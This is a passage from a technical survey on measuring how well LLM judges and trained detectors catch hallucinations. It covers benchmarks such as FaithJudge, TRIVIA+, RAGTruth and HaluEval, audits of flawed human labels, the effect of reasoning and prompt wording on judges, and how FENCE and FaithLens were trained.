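| Unwanted | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 | 67 |
| Benign | 34 | 50 | 84 |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 | 203 |

The 84.0% comes from the "unwanted" and "consistent" rows:

- sensitivity = 322 ÷ 396 = 81.3%
- specificity = 176 ÷ 203 = 86.7%
- balanced accuracy = (81.3 + 86.7) ÷ 2 = 84.0%

This calculation leaves out the 151 benign and questionable summaries, a fifth of the set. If they counted as hallucinations, sensitivity would fall to 72.0% (394 of 547) and balanced accuracy to 79.4%. FaithBench's original scoring used the worst label that any annotator gave, and counted benign summaries as consistent and questionable ones as hallucinations. By that standard, the best detectors were about 50% accurate.

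FaithJudge's advantage may have two causes. Models that summarise the same article may make similar mistakes, so the judge can recognise an error that annotators have already marked. The judge can also infer from the labels how strict the annotators were. With more examples, sensitivity rose clearly and specificity fell slightly, so the judge flagged more summaries overall. Examples from other documents may help less. When Chen and colleagues added three labelled examples to their judge's prompt, its F1 on TRIVIA+ barely changed, from 0.694 to 0.692.

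FaithJudge's drawback is that people must first label summaries of the same article, so it can't help a company check a summary of a new document. It is more useful for a leaderboard, where people label summaries of a fixed set of articles once and the judge then scores any number of new models on those articles. Among the 45 possible pairs of ten models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the human labels, compared with 16 for Vectara's older leaderboard, which used a small trained detector.

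A judge can rank models well and still report an inaccurate hallucination rate. Tamber and colleagues also ran FaithJudge with three judges on the same 511 responses from o3-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 responses (under 6%), o3-mini flagged 64, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94 (over 18%). Yet all three judges ranked o3-mini first or second among the three models compared.

### Natural mistakes in long documents

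Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ to test judges on natural errors and longer documents. They took questions and reference material from five datasets and had a large commercial model answer the questions. They kept only the questions where the model's answer shared very few words with the correct one, because such answers were more likely to be wrong. Two smaller models then answered these questions. Of the 3,224 answers in the finished set, 1,123 (35%) contain unfaithful content.

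Choosing answers this way could have left out subtle mistakes, which often share most of their words with the correct answer. The researchers checked whether detectors did better when word overlap was low and found little difference, but they only compared overlap levels within the range that their filter allowed.

Annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. The researchers then used a statistical model to identify and remove the least reliable annotators, and had three people label each of the remaining answers. Agreement between annotators was still only 0.46, measured by Fleiss's kappa.

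The guidelines include an example that may explain why people found the task hard. An answer about *Toy Story 5* describes Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer. The article supports the statements the answer attributes to Docter but doesn't give his job title, so the expected label is "not mentioned". An answer takes the strictest label given to any of its sentences, so this one detail makes the whole answer count as unfaithful.

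RAGTruth reported in 2024 that prompted models did worse than detectors trained for the task. Chen and colleagues' results on TRIVIA+ challenge that finding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a carefully written prompt, had an F1 of 0.694, compared with 0.663 for their small trained detector. The detector still led on RAGTruth's question-answering data, by 0.671 to 0.617. Chen and colleagues had used the test data to choose the detector's cut-off for flagging answers, which probably raised its scores a little.

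The trained detector and the judge scored close to each other on natural errors, but the detector's F1 on HaluEval, where the errors are planted, was 0.996. A test with only planted errors would therefore have made the detector look far better than the judge. Chen and colleagues suggest that prompted judges have caught up with trained detectors because of better models and their own careful prompt.

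Both methods did worse on longer documents. The table shows their F1 on TRIVIA+.

| Length of document | Prompted judge | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 characters | 0.712 | 0.725 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 characters | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| Over 5,000 characters | 0.621 | 0.504 |

Five thousand characters is only about two pages of text, so these are not extreme lengths. The trained detector's F1 probably fell more because the researchers left the longest 16% of examples out of its training data. F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are, so part of the fall for both methods could be because hallucinations were less common among the long documents.

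TRIVIA+ also shows the risk of replacing human labels with a judge's verdicts. A judge with three examples in its prompt scored 93% accuracy against labels from a language model, but only 74% against human labels. The two sets of labels matched only 74.9% of the time. A researcher with only the machine labels could not have noticed the difference.

### How often human labels are wrong

A judge that gives the right verdict is marked wrong if the human label is wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases among 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets. Each example had a document, a statement and a label indicating whether the document supported the statement.

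1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example. At least one of them disagreed with the human label in 40% of cases.
2. Language models then checked the explanations behind those disagreements for completeness, logic and faithfulness. This left 344 examples in which an explanation passed all three checks.
3. Five of the paper's authors reviewed these examples, with two people reading each one. An example took about four minutes on average.

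The researchers found that 159 examples (9.1% of the whole set) were ambiguous and 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label. In the other 68, the label was right and the model was wrong. The two reviewers gave matching assessments in only 52.4% of cases in the first round, so the researchers rechecked many of the examples.

One case was ambiguous because "United" and the "Red Devils" are both names for the football club Manchester United. An annotator who didn't know this could reasonably decide that the article didn't support the statement. Other cases involved rounded numbers, vague wording or missing context.

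Most of the corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported. In the examples from AggreFact's CNN summaries, supported statements rose from 47 to 62, while unsupported ones fell from 47 to 21. Part of that drop came from removing ambiguous examples. In this set at least, annotators had often been too strict or had missed the supporting passage.

The error rates don't apply to the original datasets as a whole. Seo and colleagues had already used a language model to remove about 42% of the examples as unclear or impossible to verify, and they selected the rest to balance the two labels.

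People can also be too lenient, especially when they give one label to a whole summary. *Averaging Bias* (2026) looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five language model judges flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact's CNN data, 7% in DiverSumm, 14% in HaluEval and 40% in the rest of AggreFact. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of them from each set and confirmed that some contained errors, such as swapped names and overstatements.

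The five judges did not have to flag the same sentence, so some of these cases may be false alarms on different sentences. But the paper also found that human labels for whole summaries followed the average of the judges' sentence scores more closely than the lowest score. People seem to pass a summary that is accurate overall despite one bad sentence, although the usual definition of faithfulness would fail it. They also passed some sentences that contained an unsupported detail. Labelling each sentence separately, as the TRIVIA+ annotators did, should reduce this leniency but not remove it.

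Converting ratings into yes-or-no labels can add further errors. SummEval, a widely used test, contains 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, which people rated for consistency from 1 to 5. *GraphEval* (2024) follows TRUE in counting only a 5 as consistent. But in a rubric for the same scale from *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), a 4 allows a minor imprecision that is not a factual error. Under that rubric, a summary with no factual errors could be rated 4 and therefore labeled "inconsistent". The original ratings were also uncertain, as agreement among SummEval's expert annotators was 0.41 after their first round and rose to 0.71 only after a second round to correct mistakes.

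In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reviewed original labels in SummEval and QAGS-C that conflicted with language models' verdicts. QAGS-C is a smaller set of news summaries for which three annotators had voted on each sentence. The models' accuracy rose under the revised labels. For SummEval, the reviewers checked only the first 100 of 242 conflicts, so its revised labels are incomplete.

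### Whether these audits favour judges

Reviewing only the disputed labels corrects mistakes that count against a judge but leaves those that count in its favour. Suppose a judge is right about 900 of 1,000 examples and the human labels are right about 940:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 860 | 40 |
| Judge wrong | 80 | 20 |

Because there are only two possible labels, the judge and the label agree when both are right and when both are wrong. The judge's measured accuracy is therefore (860 + 20) ÷ 1,000, or 88%. Reviewers who check every disagreement will correct the 40 wrong labels in the top row, which raises the score to 92%. They will miss the other 20 wrong labels because the judge agrees with them. The true accuracy is 90%, so the audit replaces a two-point underestimate with a two-point overestimate.

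This may have affected the ranking in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Before the corrections, MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter trained detector, came second of nine with a macro F1 (the average F1 for the two labels) of 73.4, ahead of OpenAI's o1 with 72.7. Afterwards, o1 rose to second place with 85.4, and MiniCheck fell to fifth with 81.2. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models used to help find the disputed labels, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may make similar mistakes. MiniCheck may have been overrated before, or the audit may have missed wrong labels on examples that MiniCheck classified correctly. Reviewing the examples where MiniCheck's answer differed from the label would help to settle this.

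The ambiguous examples show the effect of this selection more clearly. o1 had a macro F1 of only 9.4 against their original labels, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5. Seo and colleagues suggest that the datasets follow different conventions for ambiguous cases. The selection alone could explain much of the result. An example entered this group only if at least one of the four large models had disagreed with its label, so similar models would disagree with most of the labels too.

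The reviewers also read a model's explanation when they assessed each example. A persuasive argument for one answer could have influenced them, especially in borderline cases.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a more careful procedure to compare GPT-6 Astra with another judge, JEV, on 990 items from three tests, including HaluEval. Without seeing the labels, people reviewed all 163 items where at least one judge disagreed with the label. They also reviewed 20 items where both judges agreed with it. The paper concludes that the difference in quality between the judges was real and, if anything, larger than the original labels indicated. Both judges disagreed with the label on 26 of the 240 HaluEval items (11%), so either the label or both judges were wrong on each.

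Twenty control items are too few to rule out many wrong labels among the 827 items that neither judge disputed. Even if all 20 labels were right, as many as 14% of the undisputed items, or about 115, could plausibly be mislabeled. At four minutes per example, two people could each check the same random sample of 200 undisputed items in about 13 hours. If they found no wrong labels, the error rate among undisputed items would very probably be below 1.5%.

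## Experiments that change the judge, the prompt or the task

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels shows how often it errs but seldom why. Experimenters can learn more by running the judge twice on the same outputs and changing one thing the second time, as Tamber and colleagues did when they added labelled examples to FaithJudge's prompt. Other experiments have changed whether the judge reasons before giving its verdict, how its instructions are worded, what kind of error it looks for and which facts it can consult.

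### Reasoning before the verdict

Many prompts ask the judge to reason before it answers, in the hope of a more accurate verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) had open models judge the same answers with and without written reasoning. The answers came from HaluBench, a collection of six datasets that includes HaluEval and RAGTruth. Besides the verdict, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to "FAIL" (hallucinated) rather than "PASS".

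If the judge gives a probability, the user can choose how high it must be before an answer is flagged. Each cut-off produces a different combination of sensitivity and false alarms, called an operating point. In this invented example, a judge scores 100 hallucinated and 100 sound answers in both ways.

| Probability of hallucination | No reasoning: hallucinated | No reasoning: sound | Reasoning: hallucinated | Reasoning: sound |
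|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 5 | 0 | 35 | 1 |
| 90% to 98% | 40 | 1 | 45 | 14 |
| 50% to 89% | 20 | 19 | 3 | 2 |
| Under 50% | 35 | 80 | 17 | 83 |

With the cut-off at 50%, the judge catches 83 hallucinations with 17 false alarms when it uses reasoning, compared with 65 and 20 without reasoning. But if the user can accept only one false alarm per 100 sound answers, the judge catches more hallucinations without reasoning. The cut-off then has to rise to 90%, and the judge catches 45. With reasoning, the cut-off has to rise to 99%, and the judge catches 35.

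Reasoning had a similar effect on Lynx-8B, a version of Llama trained to detect hallucinations. It raised accuracy at the 50% cut-off from 71.9% to 83.0% but lowered sensitivity when few false alarms were allowed.

| False alarms allowed | Sensitivity with reasoning | Sensitivity without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| 3% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| 5% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| 15% | 77.9% | 71.6% |

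Models without special training showed the same trade-off. For Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning raised accuracy from 81.7% to 83.8% but cut sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate from 51.0% to 32.6%.

Chegini and colleagues traced the cause by stopping the reasoning after each token and measuring the probability the model gave to hallucination. When the model wrongly flagged a sound answer, this probability climbed until the model was almost certain. Some climb was inevitable, because these cases were chosen for ending with a high probability. But reasoning generally pushed scores towards 0% or 100%, and a cut-off can't separate wrong flags from correct ones when both score near 100%.

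The averages depend heavily on HaluEval, which the published figures imply supplied about two-thirds of the answers. On RAGTruth, where the errors are natural, Lynx-8B did better without reasoning even on accuracy (88.0% against 85.7%). At 1% false alarms, it caught 49 of the 160 hallucinations without reasoning and 11 with it. That limit allows only about seven false alarms in this dataset, so a few unusual answers could change the result. On questions about Covid-19, reasoning instead helped QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, which caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging its two scores for each answer raised this to 79.2%. The experiments didn't include any GPT model.

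### Rewording the instructions

In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads a language model's internal activity and lists the instructions the model received. They needed a judge to spot listed instructions that had no basis in the prompt or the response. With their first judge prompt, the open model Gemma-4-31B reached a kappa of 0.441 with human labels. They then made the judge prompt stricter about unsupported goals, prohibitions, changes of scope and added conditions. With the same judge model, 113 listed instructions and human labels, kappa rose to 0.705. Two people labelling such items agreed with a kappa of 0.746, so the revised judge came close to the level of agreement between people.

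The new score may be too high, however, because the researchers revised the prompt after seeing the old one's results on those 113 items, and they report no test on new items. The revised instructions may not resolve disagreements on other items. The researchers also planned to keep revising until kappa reached 0.70, so they could have stopped at a lucky result. For example, if a prompt's true kappa were 0.60, its measured kappa on 113 independent items, half of them hallucinated, would reach 0.70 or more by chance about 9% of the time. With five such prompts whose errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one would reach 0.70 is about 38%.

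Gressel and colleagues describe only one revision, and luck is unlikely to explain the whole rise of 0.26. But 0.705 is barely above the threshold, and a score on new items could easily fall below it. The usual remedy is to revise the prompt using half of the labels and report the score on the other half. The researchers did something similar for their human annotators, whose kappa was 0.532 at first. They rewrote the guidelines and measured agreement on a new batch.

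The hallucination rate remains uncertain even when a judge has a good kappa. GPT-5.5 reached a kappa of 0.760 on the same human labels, close to Gemma's. But on the same PRISM reports, GPT-5.5 found a hallucination rate of 5.1% and Gemma found 2.0%. Both judges ranked PRISM and two other systems in the same order.

Both rates would be higher under a stricter definition. Under the published prompt, the judge should accept a listed instruction if the sources contain any constraint of the same kind, even if the details are wrong. If the real instruction was to write 300 words and PRISM lists a limit of 500, the judge should not count a hallucination, because a separate score covers such mistakes. The same mistake would count as a hallucination under most of the faithfulness prompts described earlier.

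Reversing a question can also change the verdict. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-HALLU*, assembled 200 fake Persian idioms. One replaces the moon with the sun in the real saying "the moon won't stay behind the clouds". They asked six models whether each idiom was fake and, separately, whether it was real. The table shows how often the models accepted a fake.

| Model | "Is it fake?" | "Is it real?" |
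|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 94.5% | 72.0% |

A tendency to answer "no" would produce this pattern, since answering "no" means accepting the idiom in the first column and rejecting it in the second. Every idiom in the test was fake, so a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score in the second column. Mixing in real idioms would expose such a model and show how often judges reject genuine ones. The paper's appendix swaps the labels of the two questions. If the appendix is right, the columns should be swapped and the tendency is towards "yes", but the effect of the wording is just as large.

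### Kinds of error and confident mistakes

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Sol, an ordinary generative model, with five decision models as judges, using the same items and criteria. A decision model chooses from a fixed list of labels and returns a probability for each one, but writes no text. The five cost between 0.5% and 10% as much as GPT-6 Sol and answered in well under a second, while GPT-6 Sol took about two seconds.

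The test had 9,852 items from six datasets and covered five kinds of error. The table shows results for GPT-6 Sol and two of the decision models, GPT-6 Luna and one from Perplexity. The first figure in each cell is the share of errors missed, and the second is the share of other items wrongly flagged.

| Kind of error | Dataset | Perplexity | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | FAVABench | 28% / 42% | 5% / 63% | 17% / 48% |
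| False fact | HADTest | 41% / 6% | 27% / 27% | 28% / 12% |
| Invented or unverifiable fact | FAVABench | 56% / 16% | 15% / 48% | 41% / 22% |
| Invented or unverifiable fact | HADTest | 8% / 3% | 9% / 19% | 8% / 7% |
| Conflict with the source, or no support in it | RAGTruth | 31% / 3% | 2% / 70% | 6% / 29% |
| Self-contradiction | ContraDoc | 45% / 5% | 56% / 8% | 31% / 13% |
| Self-contradiction | ROSCOE | 58% / 7% | 70% / 8% | 63% / 7% |
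| Broken instruction | IF-RewardBench | 41% / 17% | 3% / 89% | 14% / 28% |

On RAGTruth, the Perplexity model and GPT-6 Sol both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. The Perplexity model missed nearly a third of the hallucinations but raised few false alarms, while GPT-6 Sol missed few hallucinations but wrongly flagged 29% of the sound answers. Much of the difference in missed hallucinations came from answers with a single error, of which the Perplexity model caught 57% and GPT-6 Sol caught 91%. On answers with three or more errors, they caught 96% and 99% respectively.

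Self-contradictions were difficult for every judge. On ROSCOE, which consists of step-by-step reasoning, all six missed more than half of them. One item from ContraDoc describes a novel as the result of a promise to a dying man and later as the result of a bet between two friends. The judge has to compare the text's statements with each other to find such an error, so checking a claim against outside evidence won't necessarily reveal it.

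These differences don't isolate the effect of the kind of error, because the datasets also differ in length, subject and labelling. On HADTest, all six judges scored 12 to 18 points higher on invented facts than on false ones, but FAVABench showed no consistent gap. Counting failures to follow instructions as hallucinations also stretches the term. In one item, the user asks for text without spaces and the model includes them, which is a mistake but not a false or unsupported statement.

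The judges were often confident when they were wrong. GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts contained 69% of its mistakes. Rechecking only the other 12% would therefore find under a third of its mistakes. GPT-6 Luna reported at least 90% confidence in 65% of its verdicts, but only 77% of those were right. The other four decision models reported confidence that high in between 10% and 30% of their mistakes.

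GPT-6 Sol had to state its confidence in its answer, whereas the decision models return probabilities through their interfaces, so their results aren't entirely comparable. Chegini and colleagues compared these two methods for detecting unsafe text, using QwQ-32B's stated confidence and the probabilities it gave to the two labels. When the model answered without reasoning, at a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 10% of the unsafe texts using stated confidence and 31% using the probabilities.

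Confidence can still help decide which verdicts need a second opinion. Liu and colleagues had another decision model, Jev, decide the 20% of RAGTruth cases in which the Perplexity model was least confident. Balanced accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.6%, at just over 1% of the cost of GPT-6 Sol. But they had chosen the 20% share using the same items, which carries the same risk as revising a prompt on its test labels. When they chose the share on four-fifths of the items and tested it on the rest, the score was 84.2%, and the lead over GPT-6 Sol was small enough to be due to chance. Second opinions didn't help on self-contradictions.

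### True facts that the source does not contain

A judge of faithfulness has to flag a statement that is missing from the source, even if the statement is true. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested this by adding short descriptions to some correct news summaries and leaving others unchanged. For example, they might describe Belfast as "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true, or "a city in America", which is false. The judge had to assess whether each of the 1,336 summaries was faithful to the article and whether it was factually correct.

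The table shows how often GPT-4o put each kind of summary in the right category, with a plain prompt and with an instruction to think step by step.

| Summary | Plain prompt | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| True addition | 41% | 22% |
| False addition | 95% | 94% |
| No addition | 51% | 73% |

GPT-4o rarely missed false additions, but it misclassified most true ones. Reasoning made it more likely to accept both summaries without additions and summaries with true ones, so it did better on the first kind and worse on the second. The overall F1 score across the three categories hardly changed (0.461 and 0.464), so it doesn't reveal this shift.

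Qi and colleagues read 30 of the mistakes GPT-4o made when reasoning step by step. In 19 of them, GPT-4o found no hallucination because it either relied on outside knowledge or treated the addition as coming from the article. In one case, it described the phrase "home nation of the United Kingdom", added after "Scotland", as factual but irrelevant, and then judged the summary faithful even though the article had not mentioned the United Kingdom.

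More knowledge may therefore make this task harder. With the plain prompt, Qwen2.5's overall score rose from 0.22 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.49 at 32 billion, then fell to 0.45 at 72 billion. The 14-billion version classified 41% of the true additions correctly, but the two largest versions classified only 19% and 18% correctly. All the additions were short descriptions placed after a name, so natural additions could be easier or harder to notice. A user who only wants to catch false statements would also not mind if a judge passed the true ones.

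In a test on Persian idioms, the judges had the opposite problem, too little knowledge. Hosseini and colleagues asked models for Persian equivalents of English idioms, then had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with web search, label each answer as correct, a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or invented. Their agreement with human labels (kappa) was 0.41 and 0.53 on GPT-4.1's translations, but only 0.06 and 0.15 on Qwen3-235B's.

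GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 59% of Qwen's translations, and Gemini on 73%. People had found 94% of the translations to be invented, so a judge that called all of them invented would have agreed with people more often than either model. GPT-4.1 often mistook an invented phrase for a real idiom with the wrong meaning. Searching may not help much, since web pages rarely mention that an idiom doesn't exist.

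### Finding the evidence and ignoring the rest

A wrong verdict can come from any step of the judge's work. *PROBE* (Zhang, Belcak and colleagues, 2026) tests four steps separately: splitting the text into claims, finding evidence for each claim, weighing that evidence, and locating the hallucination in the text. Its 12,000 test cases cover summaries, answers to questions and texts rewritten in another style. Models had the most trouble finding evidence, and training them on examples of this step made them substantially better at it. All the models did considerably better when they worked through several steps than when they gave a verdict in a single step.

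Missing evidence also caused most of the FActScore errors that Min and colleagues examined. A judge that is poor at finding evidence may gain little from longer explanations, because it would still be reasoning about the wrong passage.

Giving a judge more text can make it less accurate. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4o background facts about the people and places mentioned in a summary, alongside the article. Its accuracy on true additions fell from 41% to 25%, perhaps because it treated the background facts as part of the source. The procedure also split the summary into claims, so the extra text may not be the only cause. Another version searched the article first and looked for outside facts only where something was missing. This raised accuracy on true additions to 44%, but accuracy on false additions fell from 95% to 83%.

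Those background facts were relevant to the summaries, so they did not test whether irrelevant passages mislead a judge. GPT-4o's lower score on ME-FEVER than on FEVER is only indirect evidence that they do. To test this more directly, researchers could give a judge each ME-FEVER claim with only its original evidence, then add the irrelevant, partially irrelevant and misleading passages in turn. If the verdicts changed more than they normally do between runs, the added text would be the cause.

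### Text from the judge's own family

Jacovi and colleagues found, as did *Preference Leakage*, that judges tend to favour their own text and text from models trained on it. Liu and colleagues split their RAGTruth results by which model wrote the answers, which gives a further clue about this tendency.

| Author of the answer | Perplexity | Jev | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 54% | 66% | 80% |
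| Llama 2 | 85% | 82% | 78% |
| Mistral | 85% | 79% | 81% |

These figures are balanced accuracy. GPT-6 Sol judged text by older OpenAI models about as well as text by the other models. The two judges from other companies did much worse on the OpenAI text, possibly because its errors were harder to spot.

But balanced accuracy could hide favouritism. A judge that was lenient towards OpenAI's writing would miss more of its hallucinations but also raise fewer false alarms, and the two effects could cancel out. The share of each author's hallucinations that the judge misses would be more informative. To separate style from content, researchers could have models from several families reword the same answers, check by hand that the claims are unchanged, and compare a judge's verdicts on the versions.

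### Consistency and correctness

A judge can give the same wrong verdict every time a test is repeated, so repetition only shows whether the judge is consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured consistency and bias separately for 21 judges, using about 541,000 judgments. Two judges already in commercial use had a repeat reliability above 0.95 but also a severe position bias, meaning that their verdicts depended on the order in which they saw the answers. Swapping the answers can reveal this bias, but running the same prompt again can't, because the order stays the same.

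The benchmarks in that study test general judging, not hallucination detection, but the Persian idioms show a similar gap. Gemma3-27B was the second most consistent of the six models, giving matching verdicts to the "fake" and "real" questions for 75.5% of the idioms. But it accepted 83% of the fakes on average, more than any other model.

Raw agreement with human labels can also mislead. On MT-Bench, a conversation-based test, Norman and colleagues found that kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement for every judge. A judge that agreed with people 80% of the time would therefore have a kappa of only about 0.4 to 0.5. Some judges also moved up to 14 places in the rankings between benchmarks. A company choosing a hallucination judge would therefore do better to test candidates on its own labelled outputs than to pick the leader of a general ranking.

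## Later judges trained to explain their verdicts

Halu-J was trained on critiques that GPT-4-Turbo wrote after being given the correct label. Later researchers had the teacher model judge each claim without the label, and kept a critique only if its verdict was correct. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* to train a judge called FENCE, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

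### FENCE and its extra documents

FENCE's training claims came from eight public datasets in which people had labelled text written by models, so the errors are ones that models actually made. For each claim, Llama-3-70B wrote ten judgments, each a critique followed by a label of supported, contradictory or unverified. If any label matched the human one, the researchers added its critique to the training data; otherwise they dropped the claim. This gave them critiques for 77% of the examples.

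The filter is lenient because it allows ten attempts. A model with a one-in-five chance of reaching the right label on each attempt would reach it at least once for 89% of claims. The researchers read a random sample of 45 critiques and found 43 accurate, so the true share of accurate critiques is plausibly between 85% and 99%.

They also used Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people and things, to find more documents about each claim. They kept these documents only if Llama-3-70B's verdict on them matched the original label. For example, one claim gave the actor Chadwick Boseman's birth year as 1977, and all three tools returned 1976. The matching rule should exclude claims that are true but missing from their original source, such as the Eiffel Tower's opening in 1889, because a web search would support them.

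The table shows balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, then a collection of ten test sets.

| Model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B before training | 66.4% |
| Trained on labels only | 71.8% |
| Trained on labels and critiques | 73.7% |
| FENCE, with critiques and extra documents | 74.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, the teacher | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% |

Part of the gain from critiques may come from the claims the researchers dropped. Some datasets label a claim factual when the document supports only part of it, and Llama-3-70B's verdicts often differed from these labels. On WiCE, a test set where more than half of the claims are only partly supported, training on labels alone left the score at about 65%, while adding critiques raised it to 72%. Training a judge on the remaining claims without critiques would separate the two effects. An early version of MiniCheck, which gives a label without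 an explanation, also scored 74.7% on the whole collection.

### Using critiques to correct a generator

A critique can also tell another model what to fix. Xie and colleagues used FENCE to train Llama-3-8B, here called the generator, to write more accurate biographies:

1. The generator writes a passage. Llama-3-70B splits it into claims, the three tools find documents about each one, and FENCE writes a critique and a verdict.
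2. For each claim that FENCE rejects, the researchers ask the generator whether the claim is factual, without showing it any documents. If it answers "unknown", they have it remove the claim. Otherwise, it corrects the claim using FENCE's critique.
3. The generator continues from the revised passage, and the process repeats.
4. FENCE scores all the original and revised versions by their share of supported claims. The generator is then fine-tuned on the best versions and trained with DPO to prefer them to lower-scoring ones.

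In one example, the generator describes Ted Thompson as an American football coach born on April 17, 1953. The documents describe him as a player and executive and give his birthday as January 17. The revised text corrects his job and leaves out the birthday. The researchers remove such details because training a model to state facts it has barely learned can lead it to guess.

After this training, 65.4% of the facts in the generator's biographies were correct, up from 51.0%. The best earlier method reached 58.5%. When FENCE only ranked unedited responses, the figure was 60.9%, so the edits added about 4.5 points. The experiments don't include edits based on the verdict alone, so it is unknown how much the critiques themselves contributed.

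### How FaithLens filters its training data

Most small detectors before FaithLens gave little or no explanation. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version, for example, returns only a label. Its developers trained it on 35,000 examples generated with Llama 3.1 405B. Llama invented documents for given claims in some examples and drew claims from real documents in others, so that checking one claim often meant combining several sentences.

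Seo and colleagues built ClearCheck from Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on about 82,000 examples with answers and reasoning from the 405B model. About 25,000 of these examples require facts from several places. ClearCheck can write out its reasoning before it answers, but its accuracy was about the same with and without this step.

FaithLens also started as Llama 3.1 8B. It first writes its reasoning, then a short explanation for the reader, and finally a yes or no on whether the document supports the claim. To create training examples, Si and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Think 35,554 claims and documents from public datasets and had it write all three parts. Three filters reduced these to 11,929:

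- **Label correctness** removed 14,258 examples in which DeepSeek's answer differed from the dataset's label.
- **Explanation quality** removed 4,363. An untrained Llama 3.1 8B read the document, the claim and DeepSeek's reasoning, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to the correct label. They kept the example only if adding the explanation raised that probability.
- **Data diversity** removed 5,004. The researchers sorted the examples into ten groups by meaning and took the most central example from each. They kept a candidate only if showing it to Llama as a solved example made the correct label more probable for at least five of those ten.

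The label filter removed 40% of the examples. Some of the original labels may have been wrong, but the filter also discards difficult claims that DeepSeek misjudged. Si and colleagues acknowledge that it can leave too many easy examples, which is one reason they use the diversity filter.

### Rewarding an explanation that a weaker model can use

After fine-tuning the model on the filtered examples, the researchers used reinforcement learning on another 16,714. For each claim, FaithLens writes seven responses, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The reward is:

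> R = R_pred + R_exp + R_format

Each part is 0 or 1. R_pred is 1 if the verdict matches the label, and R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout. R_exp is 1 if a novice model, an untrained Llama 3.1 8B, gives an answer that matches the label after reading the document, the claim and the explanation.

In one of the paper's examples, the document describes *Tom and Jerry: A Nutcracker Tale* as a 2007 film, but the claim gives its release year as 1940, so the correct label is "hallucinated". The table gives the rewards for five invented responses, all in the right format, assuming the novice follows each explanation.

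| Explanation | FaithLens's verdict | Novice's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document gives the year as 2007, not 1940. | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| The document does not support the claim. | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| The document confirms that this is an animated film. | Hallucinated | Faithful | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| The document gives the year as 2007, not 1940. | Faithful | Hallucinated | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
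| The document confirms that this is an animated film. | Faithful | Faithful | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

An explanation can earn the full reward just by stating the answer, because the novice is prompted to refer to the explanation and any verdict in it is left in place. Both of FaithLens's published explanations end by stating that the document does not fully support the claim.

FaithLens still gives reasons for its verdicts, however. Its actual explanation of the *Tom and Jerry* claim quotes the document's description of the film as a "2007 animated holiday themed fantasy comedy" and notes that the rest of the claim is correct. Fine-tuning had already taught it to write full explanations, and the reinforcement learning penalizes it for moving too far from that starting point. The explanation reward also seems to have improved the writing. GPT-4.1 graded the explanations at an average of 90.4 out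 of 100 with this reward and 84.7 without it. A stricter test would remove any sentence that states a verdict and show the novice only the rest of the explanation.

The novice has to be weak for the reward to work. When Si and colleagues replaced the novice with DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, the average grade fell to 86.5, probably because a strong model can find the right answer despite a poor explanation, so poor explanations earn the reward too.

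### FaithLens's accuracy and cost

The researchers tested FaithLens on 12 tasks. Eleven came from a later version of LLM-AggreFact and one from HoVer, whose claims need evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles. They used Seo and colleagues' cleaned version of these tests. The table shows the average macro F1 across the tasks.

| Model | Macro F1 | Cost of judging 1,200 examples |
|---|---|---|
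| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |
| ClearCheck | 80.1 | not given |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | not given |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
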